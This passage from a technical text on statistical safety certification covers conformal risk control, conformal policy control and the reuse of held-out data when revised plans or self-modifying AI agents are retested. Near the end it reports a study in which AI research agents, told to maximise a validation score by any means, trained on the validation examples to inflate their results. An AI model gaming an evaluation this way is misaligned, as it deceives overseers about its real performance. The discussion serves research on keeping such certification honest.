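where σ is the largest standard deviation of the loss at any setting. If no plan on the list has a true risk above 5 percent, σ is at most 0.218, and the correction for 100 settings and 10,000 runs falls to 0.73 percentage points. The operator has to know that limit beforehand, and a single plan that fails half the time raises the correction to 1.65 points. Estimating σ from the calibration runs gives a bound that holds only with high probability, and Aldirawi and colleagues warn that putting this estimate into the rule does not by itself prove control of the expected loss.

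In a test on photographs, a program listed the objects it detected, and the loss penalised both missed objects and long lists. The target loss was 33 percent, with 200 thresholds and 2,500 calibration images. Over 3,000 random splits, uncorrected CRC had an average loss close to the target and exceeded it in about 48 percent of splits, which is normal for a method that controls only the average. The corrected version had an average loss of about 31 percent and exceeded the target in about 1 percent of splits. However, the measured loss at the last threshold was about 32 percent, above the reduced budget of about 29 percent, so the condition on the fallback probably did not hold, and the test does not confirm the guarantee.

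In another test, on artificial data with a 15 percent target, the modified loss from the simpler repair averaged 14.2 percent, and the corrected rule averaged 12.8 percent. Neither exceeded the target in any of 400 repetitions. The simpler repair left less of the allowed loss unused in this test, even though the original loss was not monotone.

### Bounding the influence of a single run

Both CRC's success with monotone losses and its failure in the counterexamples depend on what happens when one run leaves the calibration data. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, turns this into a general theorem. Let A be the rule the operator uses, and let A* be a reference rule that also sees the next run. Take all n + 1 runs and compute two averages:

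1. Leave out each run in turn, let A choose a setting from the other n, and record the loss on the run left out. Average these n + 1 losses.
2. Let A* choose one setting from all n + 1 runs, and average the losses at that setting.

Rule A is s-stable relative to A* if the expected value of the first average exceeds that of the second by at most s. The theorem assumes that the runs are exchangeable and that neither rule depends on their order. If the expected loss under A* is at most alpha − s, the expected loss under A on the next run is at most alpha.

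The proof relies on the next run being equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss under A therefore equals the expected value of the first average, and its expected loss under A* equals the expected value of the second. These two expected losses differ by at most s.

Ordinary CRC with a monotone loss is the case s = 0. Let A* choose the least cautious setting whose average loss over all n + 1 runs is within budget. As in the original proof, CRC's setting is at least as cautious as A*'s, so CRC's loss on the run left out is no larger than A*'s, and the same is true of their average losses. In the counterexample with 100 plans, however, CRC has an expected loss of 4.9 percent and A* has at most 2 percent, so s is at least 2.9 percentage points, which is more than the entire budget.

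The size of s depends on the loss. If the loss changes smoothly with the setting, and the average loss crosses the budget steeply and does not come near it at other settings, s shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For arbitrary losses on a grid, Angelopoulos gives a bound that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. With 101 settings and 10,000 runs, this bound is about 2.5 percentage points, which is even looser than D.

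The most useful application is to the harm rate among completed actions, which ordinary CRC cannot control because it can rise with caution. Angelopoulos gives each run a loss of 0 if the system acts correctly, 1 if it acts wrongly, and alpha if it abstains. The expected loss is then

P(acts and is wrong) + alpha × (1 − P(acts)).

The expected loss is at most alpha exactly when P(acts and is wrong) is at most alpha × P(acts), meaning that the error rate among actions is at most alpha. The loss is not monotone, because stopping a harmless action raises it from 0 to alpha.

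For this loss, s is at most 2 × max(alpha, 1 − alpha) × E[K] / (n + 1). K is the most places the threshold can move, in the ranking of runs by confidence score, when any single run is removed. With 499 runs and a 2 percent budget, the bound is 0.4 percentage points if K averages 1, and almost the whole budget if K averages 5. K tends to be small if the confidence scores rank the cases well, because the error rate then crosses the budget only once.

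An operator can also estimate s by resampling the calibration runs and computing the two averages on each resample. For an image classifier with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90 percent among the images it labelled, Angelopoulos estimated s at 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90 percent with uncorrected CRC and slightly above it with the corrected version. When the loss was the share of pixels wrongly marked as polyps in medical images, the estimate was about 0.00007, too small to matter. A correction of 0.006 is minor when the budget is 10 percent but would use up almost a third of a 2 percent budget. There is no finite-sample proof that the resampling estimate is large enough, so the certificate is weaker than one from CRC with a monotone loss.

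### Conformal policy control

All the methods so far need runs of every candidate plan, which is a problem if nobody has tried the new plan and a trial could itself do harm. Prinster and colleagues address this case with conformal policy control. The operator has a safe policy whose true risk is within budget, data from running it, and a new policy optimised for reward. The method mixes the two policies, staying as close to the new one as the safe policy's data can justify.

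Let π₀(a|x) be the probability that the safe policy takes action a in situation x, and π₁(a|x) the same for the new policy. For a cap b, the capped policy takes action a with probability proportional to

min(π₁(a|x), b × π₀(a|x)).

A small enough cap gives the safe policy, and a large enough one gives the new policy.

Suppose a robot chooses between a short aisle and a long one. The safe policy takes the short aisle 10 percent of the time, and the new policy 80 percent. Deliveries through the short aisle end in a collision 6 percent of the time, and those through the long aisle 0.5 percent. The cap then has the following effect:

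| Cap b | Deliveries through the short aisle | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (safe policy) | 10% | 1.05% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.6% |
| 0.75 | 27% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 3.25% |
| 8 (new policy) | 80% | 4.9% |

The operator does not know the collision rates but does know how often each policy takes each aisle, and can therefore estimate the risk of any capped policy by importance weighting the safe policy's runs. Each run's weight is the probability of its action under the capped policy divided by its probability under the safe one. At a cap of 0.75, a run through the short aisle gets a weight of about 2.7 and a run through the long aisle about 0.8. The estimate assumes that the situations the robot meets and the harm that follows each action stay the same.

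The calibration rule is CRC with these weights. Let w_i be the weight of run i, and w_max the largest weight the next run could have. A cap passes if

(w_1 L_1 + ... + w_n L_n + w_max B) / (w_1 + ... + w_n + w_max) ≤ alpha.

The method starts near the safe policy, raises the cap step by step, and keeps the last value before the first failure. If all the weights are 1, the condition is the ordinary CRC rule.

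Large weights leave less of the budget for losses in the real runs, because the imaginary worst-case run gets the largest weight. With 499 runs, ordinary CRC sets aside 0.2 percent for that run, a tenth of a 2 percent budget. At a cap of 0.75 in the example, the share is about 0.5 percent, so the method would usually stop at a lower cap. Once w_max exceeds about 10, the imaginary run alone uses up the whole budget.

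The robot can carry out the capped policy by rejection sampling. It draws an action from the safe policy and accepts it with probability min(1, π₁/(b × π₀)), drawing again after each rejection. At a cap of 0.75, it accepts every proposal to take the short aisle and about 30 percent of proposals to take the long one, which produces the required 27 percent. For large caps, drawing from the new policy and rejecting some of its bolder actions is more efficient. Neither version requires the probabilities to add up to 1, which matters when there are too many possible actions to list.

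Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

alpha + max(alpha, B − alpha) × ε,

where ε is the average relative change in the cap when one run is replaced. Unlike their result for generalized CRC, this one does not require a smooth loss, so it covers yes-or-no harm. The capped policy's probabilities change smoothly with the cap by construction, and that is sufficient.

For small budgets, though, even a small change in the cap loosens the bound considerably. With a 2 percent budget, an average change of 1 percent in the cap raises the limit on expected harm to almost 3 percent. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which become impractical to compute after several rounds of improvement because the data then come from several policies. The method instead treats the past policies as a single mixture and estimates w_max from samples.

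The method also needs a safe policy that varies its behaviour. If the safe policy never takes an action, the capped policy will never take it either, whatever the cap. The method therefore cannot certify an entirely new route that a planner proposes.

One of the two main experiments on policy control involved choosing training data. A model picked the records it was most uncertain about from three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. An artificial rule made some records off limits. With a budget of 20 percent, the method kept the rate of violations at the target while the model's prediction error fell, sometimes to a lower level than without control.

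The other experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols from a 32-symbol alphabet, and each sequence had to contain four patterns of four symbols. Without control, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80 percent. Conformal policy control held it to the chosen level, and budgets above 60 percent gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. These results show that the method can restrain an optimiser that would otherwise move far from safe behaviour. They provide little evidence about a 2 percent budget, where the worst-case run and the instability of the cap matter much more.

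### Which method to use

LTT does not require harm to fall as caution increases, so it works on unrelated plans without modification. It can also guarantee a limit on average harm. Suppose an operator runs LTT with a risk limit of 1.9 percent and an error level of 0.1 percent, and uses a fallback with a risk of at most 1.9 percent if no plan passes. The chosen plan's true risk exceeds 1.9 percent with probability at most 0.1 percent, and it can never exceed 100 percent, so the expected harm is at most 1.9 + 0.1 = 2 percent.

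The comparison of the rules below uses 100 plans, 10,000 runs of each and a 2 percent budget. LTT uses the exact binomial test with the Bonferroni correction.

| Rule | Harms allowed per plan | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| CRC, uncorrected | 199 | None at 2% |
| CRC, corrected by D | 20 | Average |
| CRC, refined correction, if no plan's risk is above 5% | 126 | Average |
| LTT, 1.9% budget and 0.1% error level | about 130 | Average |
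| LTT, 2% budget and 5% error level | about 155 | High probability |

LTT is the best choice for a list of unrelated plans and rare yes-or-no harm, whichever guarantee the operator wants. The correction by D becomes more attractive when the budget is 10 or 20 percent and there are thousands of runs. It is also easy to apply to graded losses.

If there is a single caution setting and more caution only occasionally increases harm, CRC with the modified loss is a better starting point. It keeps the exact average guarantee and works with a few dozen runs. The operator can use search data to count the harms the modification adds. For the harm rate among completed actions, LTT gives a firm guarantee. If an estimated margin is acceptable, the stability correction allows the system to act more often.

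Conformal policy control is for an operator who cannot run the new plan before certifying it. If a good simulator can replay every plan on the same scenarios, LTT gives a stronger guarantee and can certify plans that the safe policy would never have produced.

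## What happens when failed plans are revised and tested on the same data

When a plan fails certification, the team will usually want to find out why, fix it and test it again. Using the same certification data for the second test is called adaptive reuse, because those data have already influenced the plan. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), on AI agents that prepare training data for language models, sets a strict rule that held-out results count as search feedback once they guide a revision, and that the revision then needs fresh held-out data. Fresh runs are expensive, so it is useful to know how much reuse weakens the guarantee. This depends on the number of attempts and on how much each attempt reveals about the data.

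### Many attempts and well-informed attempts

Suppose a team tests 20 plans in turn, each with a true failure rate just over the 2 percent budget, using fresh runs and a 5 percent error level for each test. No plan can be fitted to its test data, yet the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. This problem is called multiplicity. Dividing the error level by 20 solves it, but a plan with no failures then needs 297 runs to pass instead of 149, so 20 attempts on fresh data can require 5,940 runs.

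Even a single retry can be just as misleading if the plan is revised using the certification data. Suppose a plan with a true risk of 5 percent causes 25 harms in 500 certification runs. An engineer reads the logs of those 25 runs and writes a special rule for each one. The revised plan then completes all 500 runs without harm. If the rules apply only to those exact situations, the true risk is still about 5 percent. Even if they also prevent a fifth of the harms in new deliveries, the risk is 4 percent, twice the 2 percent budget. Dividing the error level by two to account for the two plans tested does not help, because the second plan was based on the test data.

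*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two problems for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that score well on a fixed benchmark. The first problem is multiple testing. Picking the best of several candidates and testing over many rounds would each cause errors even with fresh data in every round. The second is dependence between the candidates and the test data, which arises only when the data are reused. The usual corrections for multiple testing do not cover this dependence, because they assume that the candidates were chosen without the test data.

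### Reporting only pass or fail

The less a search learns from a failed test, the less it can fit the next plan to the data. Suppose a separate team holds the certification data and reports only whether each plan passed. Testing stops at the first pass, or after s attempts if nothing passes. Dividing the error level by s is then enough, as it would be for a list fixed in advance. Nakkiran and Błasiok prove this by counting the plans that the search can reach:

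1. Fix the search data and any random numbers the planner uses. This determines the first plan.
2. The planner submits a second plan only if the first one failed. That failure is all it has learned from the certification data, so the second plan is determined too.
3. The same holds for every later plan, because the planner only ever gets that far after an unbroken run of failures. The search can therefore reach at most s plans, and the certification data have no influence on which plans these are.
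4. The Bonferroni argument for a fixed list therefore applies, and the chance of any false certificate is at most delta.

The planner could write the list in advance by pretending every plan had failed, and the operator could test all s plans at once with the Bonferroni correction. Nakkiran and Błasiok point out that this is often impractical, because each plan can take a lot of work to produce. With real feedback, the planner stops producing plans as soon as one passes.

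For 20 attempts, the operator needs 297 harm-free runs in total, because every attempt uses the same runs. The number of attempts does not have to be fixed in advance. If attempt t gets an error level of delta/(t(t + 1)), a weighting that Sun and colleagues use for their rounds, the levels never add up to more than delta. The first attempt then needs 183 harm-free runs and the twentieth needs 448.

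Testing that continues after each pass and ends at the first failure needs an even smaller correction for multiple tests. A team might start with a very cautious plan and make it bolder each time it passes. The planner again revises along only one path, an unbroken run of passes, so the certification data cannot change the plans or their order. Fixed sequence testing therefore applies, and each plan can be tested at the full 5 percent level.

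### Continuing after a pass

A team may also want to keep revising after a pass, not only after a failure, for example to find a faster plan. Before attempt t there are 2^(t−1) possible histories of passes and failures, and each can lead the planner to a different plan. Over H attempts, the search can reach 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(H−1) = 2^H − 1 plans. For 20 attempts that is about a million, and a plan then needs 835 runs without a failure to be certified.

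As with a fixed list, the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of plans, so it stays manageable. At a 2 percent budget, doubling the number of reachable plans adds about 34 harm-free runs. The operator needs these extra runs each time the number of attempts doubles if testing stops at the first pass, and for every extra attempt if it doesn't.

Stopping after a small number of passes falls between these cases. Nakkiran and Błasiok's theorem covers making up to s attempts and stopping at the k-th pass. If each test passes an unsafe plan with probability at most p, the chance of any false certificate is at most s^k × p. With 20 attempts and two passes, the theorem allows for 400 possible plans. An exact count gives 210, because the results before any attempt include at most one pass and can differ only in whether and when it occurred.

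Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built this kind of counting into a tool that tests every new version of a machine learning model automatically. The user states a condition, such as a minimum accuracy, and how many versions one test set has to serve. The tool then calculates how many labelled examples the set needs. To measure the accuracy of 32 versions to within one percentage point, with 99.99 percent reliability, it asks for:

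- 63,381 examples if the developers never see the results;
- 63,381 examples if they see each result but a pass retires the test set;
- 156,956 examples if they see each result and keep using the same set.

A new test set for every version would take more than two million examples. Full pass/fail feedback takes 156,956, about 2.5 times as many as no feedback. That can still be too many in practice. Renggli and colleagues estimate that two to four engineers can label 30,000 to 60,000 examples in a day, and they consider that a reasonable amount of work for 32 versions. Allowing an error of five percentage points instead of one reduces the 156,956 examples to 6,279. Developers can also use a retired test set to build the next version.

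### Reporting more than pass or fail

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule behind these counts. Suppose the feedback before a test can take M different values, and for each fixed value the test goes wrong with probability at most β. When the feedback comes from the same data as the test, the test goes wrong with probability at most M × β, because the proof adds up the probabilities for the M values.

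The rule gives the correction needed for any kind of feedback. The following table shows this correction for 20 attempts in the running example. The last two columns show the results if the operator has 1,000 certification runs.

| What the search learns from each test | Plans it can reach | Harm-free runs needed | Maximum harms in 1,000 runs | Chance that a plan with 0.5% true risk passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
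| Nothing (a single test) | 1 | 149 | 12 | over 99% |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 20 | 297 | 8 | 93% |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the second pass | 210 | 413 | 6 | 76% |
| Pass or fail, always continuing | about 1 million | 835 | 1 | 4% |
| One of five reasons for each failure, stopping at the first pass | about 24 trillion | 1,673 | none possible | 0% |
| The exact number of harms | about 10^75 | about 8,700 | none possible | 0% |

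If the testing team gives one of five reasons for each failure, such as "collision at the loading dock", the required number of clean runs rises from 297 to 1,673. Reporting exact harm counts raises it to about 8,700, which is more than the 5,940 needed to test each of the 20 plans on its own fresh data. Reusing data then has no advantage under this counting argument, although adding noise to the counts can help, as the next section explains.

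When plans are revised using complete logs, no amount of data is enough. The outcomes of n runs can form 2^n patterns, and this number grows much faster than the chance of a lucky clean record shrinks. Nakkiran and Błasiok give a deliberately silly example in which someone records the names of 20 random people and then proposes that at least 99 percent of all people have one of those names. All 20 recorded names fit this claim. The engineer who wrote 25 rules for 25 logged harms made a less obvious version of the same mistake.

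### How weak scores add up to a strong false result

These counts are upper limits, so a real search might do much less damage. But Nakkiran and Błasiok describe a simple procedure that does serious damage using only scores. It is a version of a paradox that the statistician David Freedman published in 1983.

The data consist of n records. Each record has d input numbers and one outcome, all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, so no input has any real connection with the outcome. An analyst then takes three steps:

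1. Measure the correlation of each input with the outcome. The true correlations are zero, but the measured ones are typically about 1/√n in size, and luck decides whether they are positive or negative.
2. Add the inputs together, reversing the sign of each input whose measured correlation was negative, and divide by √d to keep the scale the same.
3. Measure the correlation of this combination with the outcome on the same data.

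Each of the first d results is too weak to count as a discovery. After the sign changes, their errors all have the same sign. The combination's measured correlation is therefore about 0.8 × √(d/n), although its true correlation is zero. A combination chosen in advance would typically show only about 1/√n. The Bonferroni correction for d + 1 tests raises the threshold by a factor that grows only like √(ln d), so it fails when d is large.

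The same thing can happen to a plan with many optional components. Suppose the robot reaches a critical moment in one delivery out of ten and must brake or swerve. Each is the right choice half the time, and the wrong choice causes harm. The team has a library of rules for choosing between them, but no rule is better than a coin toss, so a plan that uses any of them has a true risk of 5 percent.

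In 500 certification runs there are 50 critical moments, so each rule tested alone causes about 25 harms, give or take a few. The planner sees the counts. It keeps the rules that caused fewer than 25 harms, reverses the ones that caused more, and lets them all vote. Tested on the same 500 runs, the voting plan gives these results:

| Rules tested and combined | Average harms in the same 500 runs | True risk |
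|---|---|---|
| 21 | 15 | 5% |
| 51 | 10 | 5% |
| 101 | 6 | 5% |
| 201 | 3 | 5% |
| 501 | 0.3 | 5% |

With 21 rules, the plan still clearly fails. With 201, it usually passes a single test, which allows 4 harms. With 501, it shows no harms about three times out of four, which is enough to pass even if the operator divides the error level by 502 to account for every plan tested. The attack works when the number of scores is large compared with the number of informative runs, which is 50 here, not 500.

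The planner needed to know only whether each rule did better or worse than average. A pass/fail report would have been useless to it, because every rule fails by a wide margin when tested alone. The important property of an answer is how much it depends on chance features of the data.

A planner can overfit to held-out data by accident. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst following a common routine with 10,000 training records, 10,000 holdout records and 10,000 attributes, none of them related to the label. The analyst looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the training data, uses the holdout set to check that each correlation is large enough and has the same sign, and combines the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier's measured accuracy was over 63 percent on both the training and holdout data, but its true accuracy was 50 percent. Dwork and colleagues note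 that cross-validation, which rotates the data between training and testing, would not have prevented this.

### What reuse does to each guarantee

Learn-then-Test (LTT) assumes that the list of candidate plans does not depend on the certification data. If the search uses only pass/fail results, the operator can restore this condition by counting every plan the search could have reached as a candidate. If the search uses scores or logs, as with the voting plan above, the p-values are no longer valid, and correcting for the number of plans tested does not make them valid. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) likewise point out in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* that the standard sample-size formula for testing T models on one test set does not provide its guarantee when each model depends on feedback about earlier ones.

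Conformal risk control (CRC) has both problems too. Suppose a team has 20 versions of the robot's plan that are equally good and fail on unrelated runs. The team calibrates each version's caution parameter on the same 499 runs and keeps the version with the least cautious setting. Each version alone has an expected harm of 2 percent, but the selected version has an expected harm of about 3.3 percent, because it is the one whose harm was most underestimated in calibration. Using fresh runs for each version would not change this, because the increase comes from choosing among 20 versions, as it does when CRC picks from a list of unrelated plans.

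Revising the plan using the certification runs breaks CRC's assumption that those runs and a new run are exchangeable. After the engineer writes rules for every logged harm, the certification runs all end safely at every caution setting, but a new run still has a 5 percent chance of harm. CRC would therefore select the least cautious setting, and the risk would exceed the budget by a wide margin.

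For guarantees about averages, there is a way to measure the damage that takes account of how informative the feedback really was. Daniel Russo and James Zou introduced it in 2016, and Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky extended it in 2017. Let I be the mutual information between the final plan and the certification data, which measures how much the plan reveals about the data on average. It is measured here in nats, and one yes-or-no answer carries at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. For n independent runs and losses between 0 and 1,

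average true risk − average measured risk ≤ √(I / (2n)).

The proof compares the real procedure with an imaginary one in which the plan is independent of the data. Let G be the true risk of the final plan minus its measured risk. For any λ > 0, a standard inequality by Donsker and Varadhan gives

λ × E[G] ≤ I + ln E₀[exp(λG)],

where E₀ is the average under the imaginary procedure. Hoeffding's work shows that the last term is at most λ²/(8n). Choosing λ = √(8nI) then gives the bound.

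If the search uses 19 pass/fail results before the final plan, I is at most 13.2 nats. With 10,000 runs, the average true risk can then exceed the average measured risk by up to 2.6 percentage points, which is more than the 2 percent budget. If testing stops at the first pass, only the number of failures can influence the final plan, so I is at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats. The limit falls to 1.2 points, and the measured harm rate would have to be below about 0.8 percent to stay within the budget. Like Hoeffding's inequality, the bound is loose for rare harm.

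This bound cannot replace the counting argument for the high-probability guarantee because, as Dwork and colleagues point out, a small amount of mutual information can make a very rare error much more common. With k bits, an error that would have probability q under independence can have a probability as high as k/(2 log₂(1/q)), so one bit can raise a one-in-a-million error to about 2.5 percent. Mutual information is an average, so a procedure can have one bit of it while revealing almost nothing most of the time and a great deal occasionally. But a single yes-or-no answer can at most double the probability of an error, because it has only two possible values.

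### How much reuse hurts in practice

Machine learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years, with less overfitting than the theory would suggest. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises two large 2019 studies. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image collections. Models were less accurate on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over to the new ones. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions, where entrants can check their scores repeatedly before the deadline, and found little sign of serious overfitting. One proposed explanation is that competing models make very similar predictions, so a long series of tests covers fewer distinct candidates than it seems to.

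Bertran and colleagues tested whether AI research agents overfit when they repeatedly use the same validation data. Agents based on Claude Opus tried to improve models on eight datasets, in some cases over several hundred attempts, and saw a numerical validation score after each one. Their validation scores stayed close to their scores on a separate holdout set throughout. The researchers propose that this happens because successful strategies can be described briefly. A fresh agent that received only a 32-token description of the strategy, and no validation data, matched the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A description that short can carry little information about accidental details of the validation set.

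In another version, the agents learned only whether each model beat the best one so far, and they did at least as well on all eight datasets. Because the agents made at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, Bertran and colleagues could also count the possible sequences of feedback. On the five classification tasks, that count gave 95 percent confidence limits of 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points around the measured accuracy, and validation and holdout scores actually differed by 0 to 1.9 points.

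The good behaviour disappeared when the agents could see the validation examples and were told to maximise the validation score by any means. Some of these tasks also used small validation sets or deliberately wrong labels, which made cheating more rewarding. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the holdout result, often because an agent had trained its model on the validation examples. The setup was deliberately extreme, but an optimiser with access to the logs of failed certification runs and a strong incentive to pass is in a similar position.

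Sun and colleagues found more errors under ordinary conditions. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and every round used the same evaluation set. In 30 repetitions with 2,000 evaluation examples, the simplest rule, which accepts the best-scoring change whenever it beats the current system, accepted about 390 changes. Of these, 75 brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 examples. Under the worst rule, 20.7 percent of accepted changes brought no improvement. Some changes had effects so close to zero that the result may be wrong even with 50,000 examples.

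Even so, the simplest rule produced a final system 7.0 percentage points more accurate than the original, and the evaluation set overstated this gain by only 0.4 points. Sun and colleagues' method reports only which change it accepts, if any, and divides the error level among all possible histories. It made no false acceptances and reached the same final accuracy. A Bonferroni correction that ignored the dependence also made no false acceptances, so the experiment does not show that dependence makes a careful test fail. But the correction was much slower and gained only 2.4 points with 2,000 examples.

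Some apparent overfitting has other causes. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, studied agents that enter Kaggle competitions. Toledo and colleagues had earlier found that choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score would raise the share of runs that win a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gain is also due to the optimizer's curse, because choosing the highest test score favors entries that were lucky on the test set. When agents measured their own performance on changing splits of the data, the average rank of their entries stopped improving after 24 hours. When they were evaluated on a fixed set that they could not see, it rose from the 72nd percentile after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours.

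Choosing the final entry on the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on untouched data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier decline to noisy evaluation, including lucky splits and bugs that produced perfect scores, rather than to agents memorising the data. Noise and selection can make the improvement on validation data larger than the improvement on test data, even without memorisation. This complicates measurements such as the one in *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents that treats such a gap as a sign of overfitting.

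The reassuring results mostly come from searches in which the good ideas were much better than the bad ones. Bertran and colleagues suggest that their agents did well with yes-or-no feedback because the differences between strategies were large enough to detect despite the noise. Certification often depends on much smaller differences, such as 4 harms instead of 5 in 500 runs. A small revision to a plan that narrowly failed is more like the minor changes in Sun and colleagues' experiment, where up to a fifth of the accepted changes were no improvement. Reused scores can therefore guide a search well but still be too unreliable to certify the plan it finds.

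## Ways to certify revised plans without losing the guarantee

A team whose plan fails certification can revise it many times and still end with a valid certificate, but it must either test each revision on new runs or reuse the same runs and learn very little from each test. Suppose again that the risk budget is 2 percent and the error level is 5 percent, and that the team wants up to 20 attempts.

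### New runs for every attempt

The most direct procedure never reuses certification data:

1. Fix the largest number of attempts, s, and give each attempt an error level of delta/s.
2. Freeze the first plan and test it on runs that nobody has used before.
3. If it passes, certify it. If it fails, open the whole batch to the search team, including the logs of every harm.
4. Revise the plan, freeze it again, and test it on a new batch.

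The revised plan may depend on everything that happened in earlier attempts. The new runs do not, so once that history is known the plan is fixed and the ordinary test applies. If attempt t has an error level of delta_t, it certifies an unsafe plan with probability at most delta_t, whatever came before. Adding up the attempts gives

P(at least one false certificate) ≤ delta_1 + delta_2 + ... ≤ delta.

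If 20 attempts are allowed, each has an error level of 0.25 percent, and a plan needs 297 harm-free runs to pass. The attempts together use at most 5,940 runs, but usually far fewer, because a test that allows no harm ends at the first harm. An operator who opens the runs one at a time can then save the unopened runs for the next plan. A plan just over the harm budget fails after about 50 runs on average, so 19 such failures followed by a success would use about 1,250 runs.

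However, the clean-record test often rejects good plans. A plan with a true risk of 0.5 percent completes 297 runs without harm only 23 percent of the time. Testing on a batch of 1,000 runs, which allows up to 8 harms at this error level, raises the plan's chance of passing to 93 percent, but 20 such batches require 20,000 runs.

Failed batches can be reused as search data. The engineer who wrote a special rule for each logged harm ended up with a plan whose true risk was 4 percent. That plan has about a 1 in 180,000 chance of passing on 297 new runs, so the engineer can read every log without weakening the certificate's guarantee.

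### Spending the error level over an unknown number of attempts

A team that cannot say how many attempts it will need can give attempt t a share proportional to 1/t². The sum of 1/t² over all t is π²/6, so the shares

delta_t = 6 × delta / (π² × t²)

add up to exactly delta, even if the attempts never end. The first attempt gets 3.04 percent and needs 173 harm-free runs. The tenth needs 401 and the twentieth 470. Twenty attempts come to at most 7,660 runs, against 5,940 with equal shares, but this schedule is cheaper for a team that succeeds within seven attempts.

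*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses the same schedule for AI agents that propose changes to themselves. It reserves half of the error level for mistakes in calibrating the evaluator that scores the changes. It also forbids resetting the attempt counter after a rejection, a rollback or a change of strategy. Without that rule, a team could call each revision a new project and test it at 3.04 percent. After 20 plans just over the budget, the chance of at least one false certificate would be about 46 percent.

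The shares do not have to follow a formula. *SGM* (2025) describes a "Statistical Gödel Machine", a system that modifies itself only when a statistical test supports the change. Its main theorem allows each share to depend on earlier results, as long as the system sets the share before it collects the new data and the total never exceeds delta. A team could assign a small share to a plan that seems unlikely to pass and a larger share to a promising one. Candidates that never reach the confirmation test use none of the error level, so the search can discard thousands of plans on its own data without reducing the error level left for later tests.

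### One reserved set that answers only pass or fail

If new runs are expensive, the team can reuse one set and restrict what it learns. The counting argument in the previous section shows that dividing the error level by the number of attempts is enough if testing ends at the first pass. Twenty attempts then share the same 297 harm-free runs. In practice, the procedure needs two teams:

1. A testing team collects the certification runs, and the search team never has access to them.
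2. Both teams agree on the definition of harm, the number of runs, the limit of 20 attempts and the number of harms allowed.
3. The search team submits a frozen plan. The testing team runs it and replies only "pass" or "fail".
4. After the first pass or the twentieth failure, the testing team retires the set. It can then hand all the runs and logs to the search team.

The testing team should log each submission's attempt number, date, error level and answer, along with a digital fingerprint of the plan's code and settings. The fingerprint lets others check that the plan in use is the one that passed. Withdrawn submissions count as attempts if the search team learned anything from them. The log should also include the harm counts, but the search team cannot see them until the set is retired.

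The counting argument can fail if the testing team's replies reveal even slightly more than pass or fail. If the team stops each test as soon as the plan has caused too many harms, a quick reply reveals a bad plan, so the team should reply after a fixed delay. Reporting that the software crashed on one of the runs adds a third possible answer. The team can instead report a crash as an ordinary failure, or check for crashes on the search data first.

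If the team retires a held-out set and starts again on new runs with another 5 percent error level, the chance of a false certificate across the two sets can approach 10 percent. To keep the total at 5 percent, the team has to divide that 5 percent among all the sets it will ever use.

The continuous-integration tool by Renggli and colleagues separates the roles in a similar way. An integration team supplies the test set and the conditions for passing, and a development team submits models. The tool counts the tests and raises an alarm when the test set needs replacing. In its strictest mode, it accepts every submission and emails the real result to an address the developers cannot access.

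Renggli and colleagues also found that comparing a revision with the previous version takes far fewer labelled examples when the revision is small. With 32 versions, 99.99 percent reliability and a tolerance of one percentage point, measuring the change in accuracy takes 267,385 labelled examples without feedback and 641,684 with pass/fail feedback. If each new version changes at most 10 percent of the predictions, these figures fall to about 29,000 and 67,000, because the difference between two similar models varies less. Only the examples on which the models disagree need labels. Similarly, if a revision affects the robot only at the loading dock, a simulator needs to replay only the scenarios that reach the dock.

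A team can also combine reserved sets with new runs. Suppose it collects five sets of 297 runs and uses each one for up to four pass/fail attempts, with an error level of 0.25 percent per attempt. The 20 attempts need at most 1,485 runs, and the search team receives a full set of logs after every fourth failure.

### Passing the error level on after a pass

Retiring the held-out data at the first pass is inconvenient for a team that wants to keep improving a certified plan. The team could validly split the error level equally among all the plans that 20 pass/fail answers could lead to, but that means dividing it by about a million. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) use the error level more efficiently in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. Several of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which wants to let makers of medical devices update their software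 while still assuring its safety.

Their method uses graphical testing, in which a certified plan's share of the error level goes to other plans. The possible plans form a tree that branches each time a plan passes or fails, and the team builds only the plans on one path through it. The shares on that path do not depend on what the other plans would have been, so the team can calculate them as it goes.

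Suppose the operator assigns an error level of 0.25 percent to each of the 20 plans the team would build if every test failed, and nothing to the others. If the fifth plan passes, its 0.25 percent is divided among the next 15 attempts, which get about 0.017 percent each. On a reserved set of 1,000 runs, a plan can pass with up to 8 harms until the first pass, and with up to 5 after it. After the first pass, a plan with a true risk of 0.5 percent has a 62 percent chance of passing, compared with 4 percent if the operator divides the error level equally among the million plans. If a second plan passes, its share moves to later attempts in the same way.

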